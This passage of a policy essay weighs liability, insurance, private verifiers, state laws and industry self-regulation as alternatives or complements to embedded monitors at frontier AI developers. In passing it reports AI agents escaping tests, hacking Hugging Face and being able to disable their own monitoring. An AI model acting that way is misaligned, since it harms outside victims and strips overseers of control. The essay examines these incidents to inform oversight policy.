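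The objection is therefore a better argument for stronger monitors than for having none. It is also a problem for libertarians who accept only voluntary monitors, because secure tenure and funding that developers can't withdraw would almost certainly require a law.

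## Could liability, insurance or private certification do the job instead?

Critics of compulsory monitors have suggested several other ways to make AI developers careful. Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, insurers can charge a reckless company more, and private certifiers can inspect developers that volunteer. The industry could also police itself, or companies could keep the promises they made this autumn. Each approach avoids some of the objections to monitors. But judges, insurers and certifiers all need to know what happens inside a developer, and they may need a monitor to find out.

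### Lawsuits and customers

In his September post, which Townhall reprinted, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a serious cyberattack, and that the market already punishes models that do things nobody authorised. After the Hugging Face attack, he thought it was good business for both companies to trade some power for reliability. On this view, developers already have enough reason to be careful, and an approval process would only interfere with product liability.

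Anthropic's behaviour gives him some support. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), Amodei revealed on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks because of worries about security and alignment. No law required the delay. Fear of lawsuits, of losing customers or of the model itself may have contributed.

But customers can only punish a developer for incidents they hear about. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI announced its role five days later. Until then, OpenAI's customers had nothing to react to, because the main model involved was unreleased.

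A victim who sues usually has to prove that the developer caused the harm and was careless. Hugging Face had unusually good evidence, because its investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions and traced the intrusion back to OpenAI's test environment. A hospital that lost its records to a botnet might never learn whose model built it. Even if it did, the proof of carelessness would be in the developer's logs and messages. A court can order a developer to hand those over, but only after someone sues, and staff may never have written down the decision that mattered.

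Damages also depend on how much harm the victim suffered, which means a company owes almost nothing for a near miss, however alarming. Hugging Face said the agent reached only five customer datasets, so a private lawsuit would probably cost OpenAI very little.

### The judgment-proof problem

Liability also does little to deter a company from risking losses larger than it could pay. Ball's example of a $5 trillion attack illustrated this weakness, which the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in a 1986 article, "The Judgment Proof Problem". If a developer worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, its owners could lose no more than their investment, so they would bear at most a quarter of the loss.

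Suppose also that the chance of this disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that a safety measure costing $600 million a year would halve it. The measure would reduce the expected damage by $1 billion a year, so it is worth buying. But it would reduce the company's expected loss by only $250 million, so the owners would be richer without it. If victims had only a 50% chance of proving who was responsible, the company's saving would fall to $125 million.

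Higher damages can't fix this, because the company has already lost everything. Executives may still buy the measure because most people would rather not cause a disaster, but in that case their caution doesn't come from liability.

In a 1984 article, Shavell compared liability with safety rules that apply before any accident. Rules work better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit, and both conditions hold for the worst AI accidents. Liability works better when companies understand the risks much better than regulators do, which is also true of AI. Monitors could weaken this argument for liability by telling regulators some of what developers know.

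In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) worries that lawsuits would make developers pay for too much. He compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners don't have to compensate people defrauded by callers. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. If someone caused harm with Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built partly on an Anthropic model, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its share of the blame. Judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases reached them. Only about half of what defendants pay goes to victims, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration.

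These objections concern misuse by customers. Ball thinks few people would dispute that OpenAI should face liability if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers. Something close to that happened to Hugging Face a year later. But Sacks is relying on liability to deal with cyberattacks, and many of the ones he has in mind would involve a customer misusing a product, which is where Ball thinks liability works worst.

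### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is now testing liability in court. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK reports that he wants a court order and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities.

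The complaint says OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the cost of one resident nuclear inspector for a year. The court might count violations differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices he considers illegal. Those profits could be far larger than the penalties.

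The case also shows how much a lawsuit depends on inside information. According to the complaint, OpenAI publicly reported only 27 of the incidents and told investigators about the rest. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's claim that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent. These are allegations, and OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

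Bonta also cites OpenAI's own reports, including its disclosure in October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring. Other developers may decide to publish less, and may resist monitors whose findings could be used in court. American law deals with a similar problem in aviation by barring people who sue for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, though they can still gather the facts themselves. Congress could give monitors' reports the same protection, but victims would then lose useful evidence.

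Liability avoids some of the objections to monitors. It doesn't put outsiders in the office or delay releases, and it costs a careful company little. It protects secrets less well, since a developer may have to show internal documents to the lawyers on the other side. It doesn't keep politics out either, because California's attorney general is an elected politician. Liability would also work better if monitors recorded what happened.

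### What would an insurer need to see?

Insurance could fix part of the judgment-proof problem by making a company pay for risk in advance. If a developer had to buy cover for the whole $2 trillion, and the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, it would pay at least $2 billion a year and could lower that premium by becoming safer. But nobody could sell that much cover, because all American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of roughly $1 trillion in 2024.

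Nuclear power has the same difficulty. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators buy private insurance and promise to share the cost of any accident that exceeds it. Together these would provide about $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about any damage beyond that. AI insurance would probably also leave the worst losses to the public.

Insurers could still improve safety below that level, if they could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. To price a policy, an insurer would want to know how often agents escape from tests, how quickly staff notice, who can stop a training run, and what the company's unreleased models can do. If an insurer had priced OpenAI's risk in proportion to its 27 public incidents when there had really been 80, it would have charged about a third of the right premium.

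The insurer therefore has to inspect the company or buy information from someone who does. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has done both inspection and insurance since 1866, when boilers often exploded. An insurer's inspector with ongoing access to a developer's systems would in effect be an embedded monitor. Libertarians would have little reason to object, because the developer would have agreed to the access in return for cover. But an insurer pays nothing for losses above the policy limit, so if it had sold $10 billion of cover, its inspector would have no financial reason to distinguish a $10 billion accident from a $2 trillion one.

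Insurers may also refuse to sell coverage. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, makers of vaccines and aircraft, day-care providers and even towns struggled to get insurance because courts had made liability so unpredictable. Insurers have another reason to be cautious about AI, since one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

Private certifiers and insurers have begun by assessing AI agents, which is easier than monitoring AI developers. Desai describes a joint scheme between an American accountants' body and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents. It combines a standard security audit with technical tests of the agents, which AIUC repeats every quarter. The scheme might help a business decide whether to let an agent handle refunds, but it isn't designed to discover how a frontier developer trains its next model.

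### Ball's offer to developers

Ball's 2025 proposal would offer developers protection from some lawsuits in exchange for accepting private oversight. A legislature would create a commission to license private regulators with technical and legal expertise and independence from the industry. Each regulator would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose a regulator to certify it and audit it once a year. In return, victims could no longer sue the developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

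A developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its regulator withdrew the certificate. It would remain liable for its own use of its models, including if a model escaped from a test. The commission would regularly audit the regulators and renew their licences, but would have no broad power to write rules.

Ball wants several regulators so that they compete to find better and cheaper methods. One danger is that developers would all choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and all the developers it had certified would immediately lose their protection. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator known for certifying careless developers.

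The threat to revoke a regulator's licence may not be credible. If one regulator had certified three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would immediately expose all three to lawsuits, and the commission might look for an excuse not to do it. Ball himself calls the mechanism a blunt instrument.

The protection from lawsuits also removes an incentive to be careful that is already too weak for the largest harms. A developer that would otherwise bear a quarter of a $2 trillion loss would bear none of it if the harm came from misuse, so the public would depend on the audits to keep the developer careful. Ball would accept a narrower version in which full protection applied only to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. OpenAI asked for less protection than Ball offers. Its June blueprint for a federal law accepts liability for severe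 harms, with no blanket protection from lawsuits. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint states this principle in only one sentence and never defines a severe risk.

Ball's plan answers the libertarian argument about consent, because a developer can decline the bargain and face the courts. It also reduces the danger of a single regulator imposing a mistaken view on everyone. But its yearly audits would have the usual weaknesses of periodic visits. Ball's later call for embedded auditors suggests that he no longer thinks yearly audits are enough.

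### Three state laws

Ball wrote his proposal partly as a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs. When Virginia acted in April, Fathom (2026) called it the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation. But the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* only requires a legislative commission to study whether such a framework would be feasible.

A Connecticut law goes further. The governor signed it on 2 June, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). Its IVO section is part of a 153-page act that also covers donation bins and cannabis (Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026)). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September. None of the three laws requires a developer to hire an IVO.

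| | What it sets up | What verification is worth in court |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Licensed regulators that compete for developers | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by others |
| Virginia | A study, due by 1 November 2026 | Nothing |
| Connecticut | A pilot from October 2027 to March 2031, with at most five IVOs | Evidence in some private lawsuits, but not in cases the state brings |
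| California | A state agency that designates qualified auditors as IVOs | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm |

Connecticut lets each applicant seeking to become an independent verification organization (IVO) propose its own definition of acceptable risk, and the state decides whether to approve the applicant. This puts Ball's idea of competing standards into practice, though with weaker rewards for developers. A developer can't use its verification as evidence if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The state can withdraw its approval of an IVO if a serious flaw in the IVO's methods leads to the kind of harm its verification of a model was supposed to prevent.

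California's law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows an IVO to take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. The IVO must be free of the company's control and can't depend on it operationally. But the law gives an IVO no right of access, so a developer can refuse to show it a document. The IVO's annual report to the state covers its own methods, governance and funding, not its findings about any developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have a right of access and would send its findings to the government.

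A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state before they carry out audits needed to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), the law bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. It also bars people from working on an audit if they were responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months.

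California may soon make its voluntary scheme mandatory. On 18 September Newsom ordered a review of further measures, including a requirement that frontier companies host an IVO on site, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. One of the four experts he chose was Gillian Hadfield. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote a paper on regulatory markets that was one of Ball's main inspirations.

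On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that would require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). This could mean resident monitors or only more frequent visits. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit how AI is used to build better AI.

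These recommendations aren't law, and legislators can't introduce bills on them before returning on 7 December. But they appeared only ten weeks after Newsom signed a voluntary scheme, so anyone who accepts certification because it is voluntary has reason to worry that it might become mandatory.

### Are certifiers a disguised form of government?

In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, an essay for the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) doubts that IVOs are much of an alternative to the state. He argues that to work, a verifier needs a licence, access to a company's private systems, and the power to demand information and withdraw a certificate. The state has to supply or enforce most of these, so it keeps its role and IVOs add a layer of intermediaries.

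California's law avoids this criticism only by giving IVOs so little power. A verifier that can't demand documents may never see the important ones, and if the state gives it that power, it effectively becomes a mandated monitor. An IVO can therefore replace embedded government officials, but it still needs inside access.

Stout also compares verifiers to credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another. Developers could do the same under Ball's plan, which is why he needs the threat to revoke a lenient regulator's licence.

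Rif Saurous, who does this work at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsom's experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would remove some of that pressure but also some of the competition that attracted Ball. Khan goes further and suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent.

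Stout would rather regulate particular dangerous abilities than whole companies. He suggests considering whether providers could check who uses their most sensitive tools, much as banks check the identity of new customers, and watch for unusual use. This seems sensible against misuse, but it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because no customer was involved.

### A FINRA for AI

Stockbrokers already have a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), FINRA, which inspects them and writes their rules. According to Leicht, versions of this idea for AI have circulated in Washington under several names. Developers would agree on minimum standards, and intermediaries would show the government that developers were meeting them.

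In August remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, Sacks said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were behind the plan, and called the word "self" in its name a "total fig leaf". In his view, the proposed body would really be a new agency that reported to the government and tested and approved models before release.

He is largely right about FINRA, since brokers have little choice about joining and its rules need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI body with compulsory members and power over releases would be a regulator, even if its founders called it something else, and would raise the constitutional problems of giving public power to a private body.

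However, an SRO doesn't have to approve releases. Leicht imagines one whose members agree on standards for investigating incidents and for continuous oversight, then choose outside organisations to check compliance. He notes that many observers expect such a body to be weak, because members who doubt the risks would water down its standards. That is likely if companies can leave the body, but requiring them to stay would make it start to look like the agency Sacks fears.

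After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other plants. The institute grades the plants, and the industry's mutual insurer uses the grades in setting premiums. Operators put up with this partly because a disaster at one plant would hurt them all, and partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could always step in. AI developers also have reason to fear each other's accidents, but they compete much harder than most utilities did in 1979, and Anthropic would not want OpenAI's engineers reading its training logs.

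An AI version would therefore need neutral inspectors. They could also pass safety lessons between companies, which Ball says might break antitrust law if they shared the lessons directly. An SRO would keep government officials out of developers' offices, but it would give the leading developers more influence over the rules than any other plan here. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against an SRO than against monitors the developers don't control.

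### What a company can take back

Voluntary monitors avoid more of the libertarian and business objections than any other option, because a company chooses whether to admit them and can limit what they cost. They can be a form of embedded monitoring rather than a replacement for it, as METR is at Anthropic. Their weakness is that the company controls how long they stay and what they see.

A developer can quietly weaken a monitor without expelling it, by moving a project to a system the monitor can't read, answering questions more slowly, or letting an agreement expire. Apollo's work at OpenAI is due to last four months, and OpenAI can decline to renew it without breaking any promise. Companies are most likely to withdraw access after a monitor finds something embarrassing. A monitor with the right to publish can at least tell the public that it has lost access.

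Desai warns that gaps in the White House accord's definitions could let two companies meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might give 20 people access to its training records for a year, while the other might pay for a week's review of its written policies. Both could announce that an outside evaluator had checked their controls. Desai recommends that assessors state in every report what they examined and what they left out, which would cost little and wouldn't need a law.

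The California lawsuit may make public promises somewhat harder to break. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safety and security were deceptive. If he wins, developers will know that a court may hold them to what they say, but their lawyers may then advise them to say less.

A contract would be firmer. Anthropic could, for example, promise METR three years of access and agree to pay a large sum to charity if it ended the arrangement early without a good reason, as judged by an arbitrator. This would give monitors much of the security of a statute without compelling anyone, but it would do nothing about a developer that refused to sign.
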